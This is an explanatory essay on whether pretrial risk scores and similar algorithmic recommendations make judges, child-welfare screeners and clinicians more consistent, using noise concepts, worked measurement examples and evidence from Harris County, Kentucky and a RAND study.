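# How algorithmic recommendations change variation among judges, caseworkers and clinicians

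## Why do decision makers differ, and where does the algorithm come in?

Judges who set bail, caseworkers who answer child-abuse hotlines and clinicians who read scans all make many quick decisions a day, and colleagues often decide similar cases differently. Courts, agencies and hospitals have brought in algorithms that estimate risk or suggest an action, partly in the hope of making decisions more consistent. The idea predates modern AI. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, as McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?*. In most of these systems, a person, the decision maker, sees the algorithm's output and then makes the final decision. Any gain in consistency therefore depends on how decision makers use the output, and they may use it in different ways.

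*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces a report that a bail judge in a large mid-Atlantic US city received about one defendant, with the identifying details blacked out. The defendant is homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. On scales from 1 to 6, the defendant scores 4 for the risk of a new arrest and 5 for the risk of missing court. The recommendation is release, on condition of reporting in person to the pretrial services office. But an officer from that office has added a note urging the judge to be stricter, citing a threat to a victim, a witness or the community, evidence of mental illness, and the fact that the defendant is already on pretrial release for similar charges.

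The court sits day and night, seven days a week, and about 60 judges staff it in rotation. A core group takes the daytime shifts, while senior judges and judges from nearby cover nights, weekends and holidays. Suppose the daytime judge follows the scores and orders release, while the night judge follows the officer's note and orders detention. Whether the defendant is released then depends on the hour of the arrest. Differences like this, which come from who decides rather than from the case, are called between-decision-maker variation. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, compares them to a lottery.

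Being assigned a stricter judge can have serious consequences for a defendant. McKay describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018, whose judge set bail at $7,500. He could not pay it and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. We can't know whether another judge would have released him.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical" and distinguishes it from bias, which is error in a common direction. If every judge in a courthouse detains too many people to the same degree, the courthouse has bias but no noise. If half the judges detain too many and half too few, the average may look sensible even though many defendants get the wrong decision.

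Level noise, one of three kinds of noise, is a difference in average strictness between decision makers. For example, one bail judge might release nine in ten defendants while a colleague with the same mix of cases releases seven in ten.

Pattern noise is a difference in how people rank or treat particular kinds of case, and it can exist even when their averages match. Two judges may each release eight defendants in ten but disagree about which eight, because one is wary of family-assault charges and relaxed about missed court dates, while the other is the opposite. Sibony and Sunstein, in their summary of *Noise*, call this the least obvious kind of noise and often the largest. They also think it is hard to remove because it comes from people's values and tastes.

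Occasion noise is a difference within one person. The same judge might release a defendant at the start of a shift and detain someone with an identical file at four in the morning. (The book's full scheme files occasion noise under pattern noise, as the Los Angeles Review of Books explains in its review, and calls the lasting remainder "stable pattern noise." The authors' summary simply lists three kinds.)

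Angelova and colleagues offer a simple model of a bail judge that helps explain where level and pattern noise come from. The judge estimates how likely each defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, and she releases everyone whose estimated risk is below some limit. Level noise arises when judges set different limits, because some will then be stricter on average even if they all agree about every defendant's risk. Judges who estimate risk differently will rank defendants differently, so they will disagree about individuals even if they release the same number, which is pattern noise.

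Limits can differ for reasons that have little to do with the defendant. When a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can see that a detained defendant would have returned to court on the right day. McKay points out that this difference may push decision makers toward harshness, though not necessarily all to the same degree. A judge who fears losing an election has more reason for caution than one who does not.

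### Which differences are worth keeping?

Some variation is useful. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, observe that differences between people can carry information about their knowledge, experience and moral views, and that in some settings this is indispensable. In other settings, people expect similar cases to be treated alike. Bail seems to belong mostly in this second group, because defendants have no say in who hears their case. Even so, decisions can differ for at least three respectable reasons.

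Of the reasons decision makers differ, local conditions are the easiest to accept. A county with good supervision and court-date reminders can safely release people whom a county without them might hold. This justifies differences between courts, but it does little to justify differences between two judges in the same courthouse.

Private information, meaning facts that the decision maker has and the algorithm lacks, is a stronger reason but harder to pin down. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, give a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo as examples. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, reproduce a form from Harris County, Texas, on which a magistrate recorded that the defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. The county's data included the missed date but not the reason for it. A judge who releases this man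 and detains another with the same record in the data is responding to a real difference between them.

Private information also includes many weak or irrelevant cues. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts from cues such as demeanor and the judge's own fatigue, and Angelova and colleagues give the example of whether the local football team won that week. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decide from the written report, before the hearing, so two judges with the same report have the same private information and can differ only in how they use it.

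Decision makers also differ in skill. If one judge really is better at telling who will come back to court, forcing her to decide as her colleagues do would make decisions worse. That is a good reason not to constrain her, but it doesn't help the defendants assigned to her less skilled colleagues.

The remaining variation comes from chance: the shift, the judge's mood, or a dislike of some type of defendant that has no predictive value. No one defends this variation, but a rule strict enough to remove it may also remove the judge's freedom to notice the man who was in custody elsewhere. Manchanda and colleagues connect this to an old legal debate between rules, which are predictable but can miss individual circumstances, and standards, which leave room for those circumstances but also for inconsistency.

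### What the decision maker sees

In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest, prior convictions and pending charges. The point totals run up to 73 for missing court and up to 30 for a new arrest, and the tool groups them into the two 1-to-6 scores that judges see. A fixed table turns the pair of scores into a recommendation. The tool recommends release without conditions for the lowest scores and release with check-ins by phone or in person for middling ones. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, whatever the other score. The report also gives the judge facts the tool doesn't use, including race, gender, address and a description of the charges. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions, require money bail, or order detention. The hearing is held by video link from the jail and generally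 lasts less than five minutes.

Other courts present the same kind of information differently. In the Kentucky system that Albright (2025) studies in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a pretrial officer phoned the judge and reported a risk level of low, moderate or high, but not the points that determined it. The judge decided within a few minutes.

Staff at a child-abuse hotline decide whether to investigate a family. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, in Pennsylvania, has used an algorithm, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help with this decision since 2016. A call screener takes the report, checks who lives in the household, and runs the tool, which uses county records to estimate how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from the home within two years. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20. The screener and a supervisor then "screen in" the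 report for investigation or "screen it out."

The screener sometimes sees a label instead of the score. Under the county's policy as of April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 shows as "high-risk protocol," and the software sets the default decision to screen-in. A score of 1 to 12 where every child is at least seven shows as "low-risk protocol," with a default of screen-out. Supervisors can change either default. The investigator who later visits the family never sees the score, so the tool directly influences only decisions made at the hotline. One of the county's stated aims is to make screeners more consistent "in their use of data," which is a narrower aim than having them all reach the same decision.

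Clinics use algorithms in several ways. For an AI reading, software analyzes a scan or a heart tracing and adds a probability, a suggested diagnosis or a mark on the suspicious spot. The clinician looks at both the image and the reading before writing a conclusion. Some systems show the reading immediately, while others wait until the clinician has formed a view. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites studies of AI readings for electrocardiograms, skin disease and ultrasound scans of trauma patients. An alert interrupts the clinician with a message in the patient's electronic record when a prescription or test result meets some condition, and the clinician acts on it or dismisses it. McKay notes that algorithms in mental health care can estimate how likely a patient is to harm themselves or others, and a professional then decides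 whether to hospitalize the patient. In all these cases, the clinician can usually examine the patient or the image directly, which gives them more private information than a bail judge gets from a few pages.

### Scores, recommendations and overrides

A risk score is an estimate of how likely an outcome is, while a recommendation is a suggested action. People often confuse the two. Albright's work is largely an argument against this, because turning a score into a recommendation requires a value judgment that data cannot supply. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask, for example, whether a 20, 35 or 45 percent chance of reoffending should count as high risk. A lower cutoff identifies more of the people who would reoffend, but it also leads to the detention of more people who would not.

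A Kentucky law shows that a recommendation is separate from the risk estimate it is based on. The state's tool gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, with 14 and above counting as high risk, and judges could already learn the risk level. In June 2011, the law began to recommend release without money bail for everyone below 14, but the scoring did not change. If legislators had set the cutoff at 2 instead, far fewer defendants would have had a recommendation in their favor, though their estimated risk would have been the same.

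The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), used in many American counties, is designed to keep scoring separate from recommending. It turns nine factors, such as age and prior convictions, into two scores from 1 to 6 and a flag for violence, according to *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports courts that use the tool. APPR's *Promoting Success* states that the PSA itself makes no recommendation to release or detain. Each locality writes its own table linking scores to levels of release, and APPR advises that this table should never include detention. The mid-Atlantic city's table does include it, so judges in two places could receive different recommendations for a defendant with the same scores.

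An override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation. A harsh override is stricter than the recommendation, and a lenient override is milder. If the night judge detains the homeless defendant, that is a harsh override. Releasing someone whose report recommends detention would be a lenient one. At the hotline, investigating a family after a screen-out default is harsh, and dismissing a report after a screen-in default is lenient. The labels fit medicine less well, since disagreeing with an AI about a shadow on a lung is neither strict nor mild. A decision maker who sees only a score, with no recommendation, technically has nothing to override.

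The adherence rate is the share of recommendations that a given decision maker follows. It depends partly on how much effort an override takes. A Kentucky judge only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk." In Allegheny County, the default stands unless a supervisor changes it.

### Two expectations

An algorithm gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, concludes that algorithms eliminate noise and to that extent prevent unequal treatment. This is plainly right when the algorithm makes the decision itself. Sunstein elsewhere distinguishes algorithms that decide from algorithms that advise. An algorithm that advises makes people more consistent with one another only if its advice changes their decisions and brings those decisions closer together.

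An algorithm might reduce variation among decision makers by giving them a common reference point. Suppose one judge puts a homeless defendant's chance of a new arrest at 20 percent and another puts it at 50. If both see the same score and adjust toward it, the gap shrinks. A recommendation may add to the score's influence. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, treat it as a default that judges and doctors are reluctant to depart from, since a decision that goes against the advice and turns out badly is harder to excuse. Less variation does not guarantee accuracy, though, because if the score is wrong, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake.

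The rival expectation is that differences among judges will persist but take a new form. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models each judge's responsiveness to recommendations separately from the rule she would follow without an algorithm. Judges may not be equally responsive. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) reports that whether people accept contrary advice varies from person to person, depending on their confidence in their own view, which is sometimes misplaced, and on how confident the AI appears. A strict judge may accept every recommendation to detain but reject many recommendations to release, while a lenient judge does the reverse. A judge may defer to the algorithm on drug charges but never on domestic violence, or defer mainly when tired. Two judges who used to agree could start to disagree if one follows the advice and the other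 ignores it.

High adherence would not show which expectation is right, because judges who follow the recommendations equally often can still release different numbers of people. For example, two judges might see the same 100 defendants, with recommendations to release 80 and detain 20. The strict judge detains all 20, plus 10 of the 80 recommended for release, and so releases 70 people. The lenient judge releases all 80, plus 10 of the 20 recommended for detention, for a total of 90. Both judges have followed 90 of the 100 recommendations.

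## How is variation measured, and how can advice shift it?

A better measure of consistency than adherence uses an imaginary courthouse where every judge decides every case. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, arrange such decisions in a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each defendant, marking 1 if bail is granted and 0 if it is refused. If the judges agreed perfectly, each column would contain only 1s or only 0s. The average of a row is that judge's release rate. Level noise is the standard deviation of these rates, which is roughly how far a typical judge's rate is from the courthouse mean.

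### Splitting noise into its parts

*Noise* relates the parts in a formula, which Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply to cancer doctors who outline tumors before radiation treatment:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise is the total unwanted variation in judgments of the same case.

Suppose two judges estimate the chance that each of two defendants will miss court. One judge says 40 percent and 60 percent, and the other says 20 and 60. Their averages are 50 and 40, so each judge is 5 points from the mean of 45, and level noise is 5. After adjusting for those averages, the first judge is still 5 points high on the first defendant and 5 points low on the second, and the second judge is the reverse, so pattern noise is also 5. System noise is the square root of 5² + 5², or about 7.1. Because the parts add as squares, a reform that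 removed all the level noise would only reduce the total from 7.1 to 5.

Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, give the book's second formula, which separates occasion noise from the rest of the pattern term:

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The direct way to separate these two is to show the same person the same case twice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists assessed the same biopsies on two occasions. The two sets of assessments had a correlation of only 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

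When people cannot be given the same cases twice, Doherty and colleagues recommend fitting a formula to each person's past decisions. The part the formula predicts is the person's policy, and the rest is inconsistency. When 16 insurance managers rated job applicants from their files, the formulas' predictions for new files correlated with the managers' own ratings at 0.45 to 0.70. Doherty and colleagues object to calling the predictable part noise, because stable differences between people often reflect honest differences of opinion.

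The remainder is not all noise either. Manchanda and colleagues fitted many simple formulas to the decisions of each of 21 magistrates in Harris County and found that 2 to 33 percent of a magistrate's decisions fit none of them. They then read the records for a sample of these decisions and found that every one involved a data error, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. A researcher with only the database could have mistaken all of these for occasion noise.

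The formulas also suit graded judgments better than yes-or-no decisions. Suppose two judges rank every defendant identically, but one releases 80 percent and the other 70. They disagree on 10 percent of defendants, only because one sets a stricter limit. Yet the formulas assign nine-tenths of the squared system noise to the pattern term, because all their disagreement falls on a tenth of the cases. For release decisions, it is clearer to report each judge's release rate and the share of cases on which judges disagree.

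### How adherence changes release rates

Now suppose the court introduces a tool. Let *h* be the share of defendants a judge would release unaided, and *q* the share the tool recommends releasing. In a share *a* of cases, the judge adopts the recommendation whatever it is, and in the others she decides as she did before. If she defers equally often in every type of case, her new release rate *r* is *aq* + (1 − *a*)*h*. Subtracting *q* from both sides gives:

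*r* − *q* = (1 − *a*)(*h* − *q*)

A judge who defers to the tool in half her cases therefore ends up half as far from its release rate as she started. The table applies this to three judges and a tool that recommends releasing 85 percent of defendants.

| | Release rate without the tool | If all defer in 50% of cases | If they defer in 80, 50 and 0% | If they defer in 0, 50 and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
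| Lenient judge | 80% | 82.5% | 84% | 80% |
| Middle judge | 70% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Strict judge | 60% | 72.5% | 60% | 80% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 20 points | 10 points | 24 points | 2.5 points |

If both judges defer equally to the tool, the 20-point gap between them halves. If the lenient judge defers most and the strict judge ignores the tool, the gap widens to 24 points. If the strict judge defers most, it nearly closes. Average deference is about 43 percent in both of the last two columns, so it cannot show whether a tool has made judges more alike. That depends on whether the judges who initially differed most from the tool follow its advice most.

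In this model, uneven deference can never widen the gap between the judges beyond 25 points, which is the strict judge's original distance from 85 percent. All three judges start below 85 percent, and deferring can only move them toward it.

That limit disappears if judges defer more to one kind of recommendation than the other. Two judges might each release 70 percent of defendants unaided, both among those the tool would release and among those it would detain. If one judge accepts every recommendation to detain and ignores every recommendation to release, she releases 70 percent of the 85 percent recommended for release and nobody else, or 59.5 percent of all defendants. If her colleague does the opposite, he releases 95.5 percent. Their release rates, which were the same without the tool, now differ by 36 percentage points.

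Deference is also hard to observe, because a judge can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it. Suppose the strict judge ignores the tool but releases only people it recommends releasing. She agrees with it on the 60 percent of defendants she releases and on the 15 percent it recommends detaining. Her adherence rate is 75 percent, even though the tool had no effect on her. To estimate its influence, researchers need to know what she would have decided without it.

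### Equal rates can hide disagreement

Override rates do not show how often judges disagree with each other. Suppose two judges each override 20 percent of the recommendations to release. If they detain the same defendants, they never disagree about these cases. If they choose independently, each has a 16 percent chance of being the only one to detain a given defendant, so they disagree 32 percent of the time. If they never detain the same defendant, they disagree 40 percent of the time.

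Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, gives the general rule. If two judges release shares *p* and *s* of the same cases, they must disagree on at least the difference between *p* and *s*, and at most *p* + *s* or 2 − *p* − *s*, whichever is smaller. Fischman tests the rule on the US Supreme Court, where the justices vote on the same cases. Between the 2000 and 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 percent. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed on anywhere from 33 to 91 percent of cases, and they actually disagreed on 41 percent.

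The true level of disagreement among judges may be well above the minimum, even though judges presumably share some idea of which cases are strong. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, uses the fact that appeals pass through several stages of decision to set a higher minimum. It concludes that decision makers disagree about at least 17 percent of appeals, which is two and a half times the estimate from existing methods and large for a system that approves only 14 percent of appeals.

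### Comparing judges who share a rota

Outside appeal courts, two judges rarely decide the same case. To compare judges, researchers therefore look for quasi-random assignment, where a rota or shift determines which judge hears which defendant. Economists often use the same arrangements to study the effects of the decision itself. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, a practical guide by Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), for example, includes a case study of the effects of pretrial detention.

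Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, explain that assignment may be as good as random only among cases that could have gone to the same people. The US patent office, for instance, first sends each application to a group of specialists, then assigns it more or less by chance to one of them. A fair comparison is therefore limited to one group and period. In the mid-Atlantic city, it would also be limited to the same kind of shift, because people arrested at night may differ from those arrested during the day.

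Even with perfect random assignment, a judge's observed release rate is an estimate of her long-run rate. A judge who releases 70 percent in the long run and hears 100 cases has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so her observed rate could easily be 65 or 75 percent. If 60 identical judges heard 100 cases each, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by about 20 points through luck alone, which is as wide as the gap between the three imaginary judges in the table.

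The usual correction is to subtract the variance due to sampling. If the observed rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, their variance is 36, of which sampling accounts for about 21. That leaves 15, so the true standard deviation is about 3.9 points. Angelova and colleagues make a similar correction when they estimate how many judges do better or worse than an algorithm. Without this correction, a study with 400 cases per judge before a tool is introduced and 100 afterward could find that variation among judges had increased even if their true rates had not changed.

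Assigning cases by rota lets researchers compare judges' release rates, but it doesn't show whether two judges would release the same people. Manchanda and colleagues tried to estimate this by matching similar cases in the Harris County data. The same magistrate made the same ruling in similar cases 76 percent of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. Matched cases may still differ in ways the data don't record, such as the reason for a missed court date. Because these differences lower both figures, the gap between them is better evidence of disagreement among magistrates than either figure alone.

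The Harris County study also shows why averages over all cases are not enough to measure variation. It estimates that two of the magistrates would disagree in 94 percent of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger, which is an example of pattern noise. The estimate relies on models of how each magistrate decides, because the magistrates did not hear the same cases.

### Giving everyone the same case

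Having several people judge the same cases fills in the grid directly. This design suits medicine, where many doctors can read the same scan. The review *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* explains that the medical literature usually calls agreement between people inter-rater reliability and one person's agreement with themselves intra-rater reliability.

A questionnaire is hard to make realistic for judges. Fischman notes that it has no lawyers arguing each side and no real person facing the consequences, and that judges may refuse to take part if they fear the results will support reforms they oppose. Busy judges may also answer carelessly, which would look like noise.

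Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, avoided the problem of carelessness by studying an exam for judicial posts in Poland, on which candidates' careers depend. Candidates had six and a half hours to sentence an offender from a court file of more than 100 pages, and all 232 in the study saw the same file. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 percent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine. Two candidates picked at random would therefore choose different types of punishment about 61 percent of the time.

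This is strong evidence of system noise, but a single case is not enough to separate its components. A candidate who sent this offender to prison might be harsh with everyone, harsh only about this crime, or harsher than usual that morning. To distinguish these possibilities, the same people would have to judge many cases, some of them twice.

The design can also test the effect of advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. Some reviewed them unaided, while others saw a machine's estimate. Those who saw the machine's estimate gave final answers that were more accurate and closer to one another. The unaided group was needed for comparison because reviewing the estimates might have brought people closer together even without advice.

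People in another group saw no machine estimates and instead reviewed pairs of apartments they had ranked differently from most people. Their answers also became more consistent, so advice is not the only way to reduce variation. The experiment is good evidence that a shared number can bring estimates closer together, but weaker evidence about judges, who have professional habits to defend and often face a yes-or-no choice.

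### Introducing the tool

The simplest way to study a tool's effect in a real court is to compare decisions before and after the court adopts it. But other things often change at the same time, such as bail law, the roster of judges or the kinds of case that reach a hearing. Comparing the court with similar courts that did not adopt the tool helps, if such courts exist.

Judges can also appear to converge by chance. Some look unusually strict in the first period only because they happened to hear difficult cases, and they will usually look closer to average in the next.

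Fischman adds that comparing release rates before and after judges receive algorithmic advice often cannot show whether inconsistency fell. Two judges who each release defendants in 70 percent of cases could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 60 percent of them. If both judges move to 80 percent, the range becomes 0 to 40 percent, so their actual disagreement could have risen or fallen. A large enough rise in release rates does limit disagreement, since two judges who each release 95 percent can disagree on at most 10 percent of cases. Any policy that made judges that lenient would have the same effect, even without an algorithm.

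Researchers can get stronger evidence that the tool itself caused a change by deciding at random, case by case, whether the judge sees its output. However, a judge who has used the tool for months may think differently even when she can't see it, so those cases may not show how she would decide if she had never used it. A doctor may also heed the first few alerts and ignore the hundredth. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* reviews 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, of which only 51 dealt with such effects of repeated use. It proposes assigning people instead of cases, so that some always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered dates. Researchers can then separate the effect of first using a tool from the effects of getting used to it and of losing it.

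Randomizing which decision-makers receive recommendations is also a suitable way to study variation, but it requires many decision-makers. One field experiment on pretrial release randomized access to recommendations for a single judge, so it can show a lot about that judge but cannot measure differences between judges. Even with 30 judges in each group and a precisely measured release rate for each judge, a trial would reliably detect a fall in spread only if it were about 40 percent or more.

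### Telling narrowing from reshaping

The most basic measure is the spread of release rates among judges with comparable cases, with and without the tool, after correcting for sampling error. A smaller spread means less level noise, but judges may still disagree about individual defendants. A study should therefore also measure case-level disagreement, ideally by giving the same files to several judges with and without the tool. If the spread falls but this disagreement does not, judges have become more alike on average, but a defendant's outcome still depends on which judge hears the case.

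How much judges differ in following the tool's recommendations helps to explain either result. Researchers should measure adherence separately for recommendations to release and to detain, because a single rate would hide the fact that the two judges each accepted only one kind. They should also compare each judge's adherence with how often that judge would have agreed with the tool without seeing its recommendations. A wide spread in adherence is most worrying when the judges whose own rates were furthest from the tool's are the ones who ignore it.

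The last measure is how often each judge overrides the tool, by type of case and by risk score. A judge who is simply stricter than the tool will mostly override release recommendations for people whose scores are just below the cutoff, while one who ranks defendants differently will also override some for people with low scores. Only a breakdown by type of case would show which kinds of defendant each judge singles out, and that takes a lot of data. If a judge receives 20 release recommendations in family-assault cases and overrides 4 of them, the standard error on her 20 percent override rate is about 9 percentage points.

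## Did pretrial risk scores bring judges closer together?

Bail judges still differ widely in places where they have had risk scores or release recommendations for years. It is harder to say whether they differed even more beforehand, because researchers have mostly studied how reforms changed the average decision rather than how much judges differed from one another.

### Harris County's magistrates

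Until 2019, magistrates in Harris County set misdemeanor bail from a written schedule, which started at $500 and rose in $500 steps depending on the charge and the defendant's record. Hearings lasted a minute or two, and the magistrate nearly always set the scheduled amount, so two magistrates would usually have set the same bail for the same defendant. Most defendants couldn't pay it. Pretrial staff already recommended release for some defendants, but *Judging Risk*, a law review article on how judges use risk assessments, reports a federal judge's finding that the county's judges departed from these recommendations up to 66 percent of the time.

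A consent decree, a court-supervised settlement, ended that system in 2019. Most people arrested for misdemeanors now go home soon after booking, without a hearing. Magistrates hear the more serious cases, such as domestic violence or a new charge against someone already on release. They grant either a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, or a secured bond, which does. Pretrial staff still interview defendants and send the magistrate a recommendation.

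Manchanda and colleagues narrowed 531,921 cases filed between January 2020 and January 2025 to 22,361 rulings by 21 magistrates, who refused a personal bond 82.5 percent of the time. They modeled each magistrate's decisions with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has more than one earlier warrant, that end in a predicted ruling. They set aside the roughly 18 percent of rulings that none of the best trees predicted correctly, then fitted a single tree to each magistrate's remaining rulings. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree no more than five questions deep reproduced at least 85 percent of those rulings.

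Most magistrates follow something close to a rule, but the rule differs from one magistrate to another. Decision trees that got about 6 percent of one magistrate's rulings wrong did far worse on the rulings of two colleagues. The defendant's age helped predict the rulings of all 21 magistrates, and the number of earlier warrants helped for 19, but only some magistrates gave weight to gender and homelessness. Differences in overall strictness could also contribute to the disagreements the trees predict, such as those over young defendants.

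The study found that magistrates agreed with themselves on similar cases 76 percent of the time and with colleagues about 55 percent, but these figures need more caution. Manchanda and colleagues compare the 55 percent with the 50 percent they would expect from guessing. But two magistrates who each refused a personal bond to a random 82.5 percent of defendants would agree about 71 percent of the time, because they would usually both refuse. An average as low as 55 percent probably means that refusal rates differ a lot between magistrates, or that the matched cases contain many more grants than the full set. The magistrates' caseloads also differed slightly, since a program predicting from the details of a case which magistrate had heard it was right about 13 percent of the time, against 5 percent by chance.

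The researchers also removed about 34,600 cases, more than half of those in the data at that stage, in which pretrial staff had found the defendant eligible for a personal bond and the magistrate had granted it on paper. This left the more contested cases, and magistrates would look more alike if the paper releases were included. A magistrate who readily approves releases on paper also leaves herself harder cases for hearings, which could make her look stricter than she is.

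None of this undermines the finding that magistrates who receive recommendations still apply different rules. But every ruling in the study dates from after the decree, so the study cannot show whether magistrates would differ more without the recommendations.

### Kentucky makes release the default

Evidence from Kentucky comes closer to an experiment. In June 2011, a state law introduced release recommendations and made the risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. The recommended default for low- and moderate-risk defendants was release without money bail, and a judge who wanted money bail had to override it. Albright uses the same law to study what a recommendation adds to a risk score.

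Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, followed the reform through more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges granted release without money bail to 35 percent of low-risk defendants before the law and 57 percent afterward. Yet the share of defendants who got out of jail before trial by any route rose only from 63 to 67 percent, because many had already been getting out by paying bail. A defendant who would once have paid $500 and now leaves without paying raises the rate of release without money bail but not the overall release rate.

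Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on the same reform, show that the small rise in the release rate reversed within a couple of years, leaving the rate below its level before the law. They also calculate that if judges had always followed the default, the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points instead of 4. The 37 points may be somewhat off, because the brief gives 63 and 67 percent as the rates for those defendants alone, while Stevenson's article gives the same figures for all defendants. On either reading, judges were far from always following the default.

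The response also varied by region. Judges in rural counties, where most defendants are white, increased non-financial release more than judges in cities, where more defendants are Black. As a result, the gap in non-financial release between white and Black defendants widened statewide. When Stevenson allowed for regional differences in trends, she found no effect of the law on racial disparities in pretrial detention.

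A made-up example shows how this can happen without any judge treating Black and white defendants differently. Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, a city has 500 of each, and judges in both places grant non-financial release to 35 percent of defendants, regardless of race. After a reform, the rural judges grant it to 65 percent and the city judges to 45 percent, again regardless of race. Across both places, about 58 percent of white defendants then receive it, but only 48 percent of Black defendants do. The gap of more than 9 points comes entirely from where people were arrested.

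In the example, the reform also took the two places from no difference to a 20-point difference. Something similar may have happened in Kentucky, where the statewide racial gap widened. If the rural counties had started well behind the cities, their larger increase would first have brought the two closer together, and the racial gap would more likely have shrunk or reversed. This evidence is indirect and concerns regions, not individual judges, but it hints that the same default, announced to every judge in the state on the same day, made some differences larger.

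### The distance between Kentucky judges

Stevenson and Doleac rank individual judges by how often they granted non-financial release to low- and moderate-risk defendants under the new law, when it was the recommended default for all of them. Some judges almost never granted it, while others did so for more than 70 percent. The median judge granted it to 37 percent, and so overrode the default in nearly two-thirds of cases.

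The median can be lower than the 57 percent for low-risk defendants because it also includes moderate-risk defendants, whom judges have more reason to hold, and counts each judge once, however many cases the judge heard. If Stevenson and Doleac also used data from later years, the fading of the reform would lower the median further.

Part of the spread may come from where judges sit, since the ranking covers the whole state and counties differ in their pretrial supervision and their voters. Stevenson and Doleac argue that elected judges have a strong incentive to avoid looking soft on crime. That would help explain why the median is low, but it would explain differences between judges only if some face more pressure than others. Local conditions seem very unlikely to account for the full range, which runs from almost nobody to seven in ten.

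The ranking is a snapshot, and Stevenson and Doleac give no matching one from before June 2011. It nevertheless puts a limit on what the law can have achieved, if we return to the simple model in which a judge adopts the recommendation in a share *a* of cases and otherwise decides as she would have done unaided. Here the recommendation is always release, so *q*, the share the tool recommends releasing, is 1. The model then becomes:

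1 − *r* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

A judge who never grants non-financial release has an *r* of 0, so the left side equals 1. The right side can equal 1 only if both *a* and *h* are 0, meaning that she would have granted it to nobody without the law and that the law never changed her mind. The judges at the bottom of the ranking had the most room to increase their rates of non-financial release, but those rates must have barely changed.

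A judge at the top of the range, who grants non-financial release to 70 percent of these defendants, may always have done so. Or she may have granted it to 40 percent before the law and then deferred to the default in half her cases, which also gives 70 percent. Either way, advice to release cannot have made her stricter. Since the bottom of the range did not rise and the top did not fall, the law either left the distance between the strictest and most lenient judges unchanged or widened it.

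This reasoning assumes that the same judges sat before and after the law, and that none became stricter in reaction to it. Some judges near zero may have heard very few cases. Judges in the middle could also have moved closer to one another while the extremes stayed apart, which would lower the standard deviation but not the range. But the default makes no difference to a defendant assigned to a judge at the bottom who ignores it.

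### Following advice to release

When a tool recommends release, a judge's adherence rate is the share of those defendants she releases. It therefore measures her strictness, whether or not she pays attention to the tool. If adherence to release recommendations varies widely among judges, they differ widely in how often they release the people recommended for release.

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organization RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who followed them at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who did so at a low rate.

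The area a judge represented, the judge's age and the judge's earlier occupation all helped predict adherence. Only the area could plausibly reflect a difference in local conditions that is worth keeping. A judge's earlier occupation doesn't justify giving a defendant a higher chance of jail. Half of the variation was unrelated to any characteristic of the judges that the researchers observed. Some of that half may be chance, because adherence rates are imprecise for judges who hear few cases. The rest presumably comes from judges' outlooks and habits, which a court can't infer from their backgrounds.

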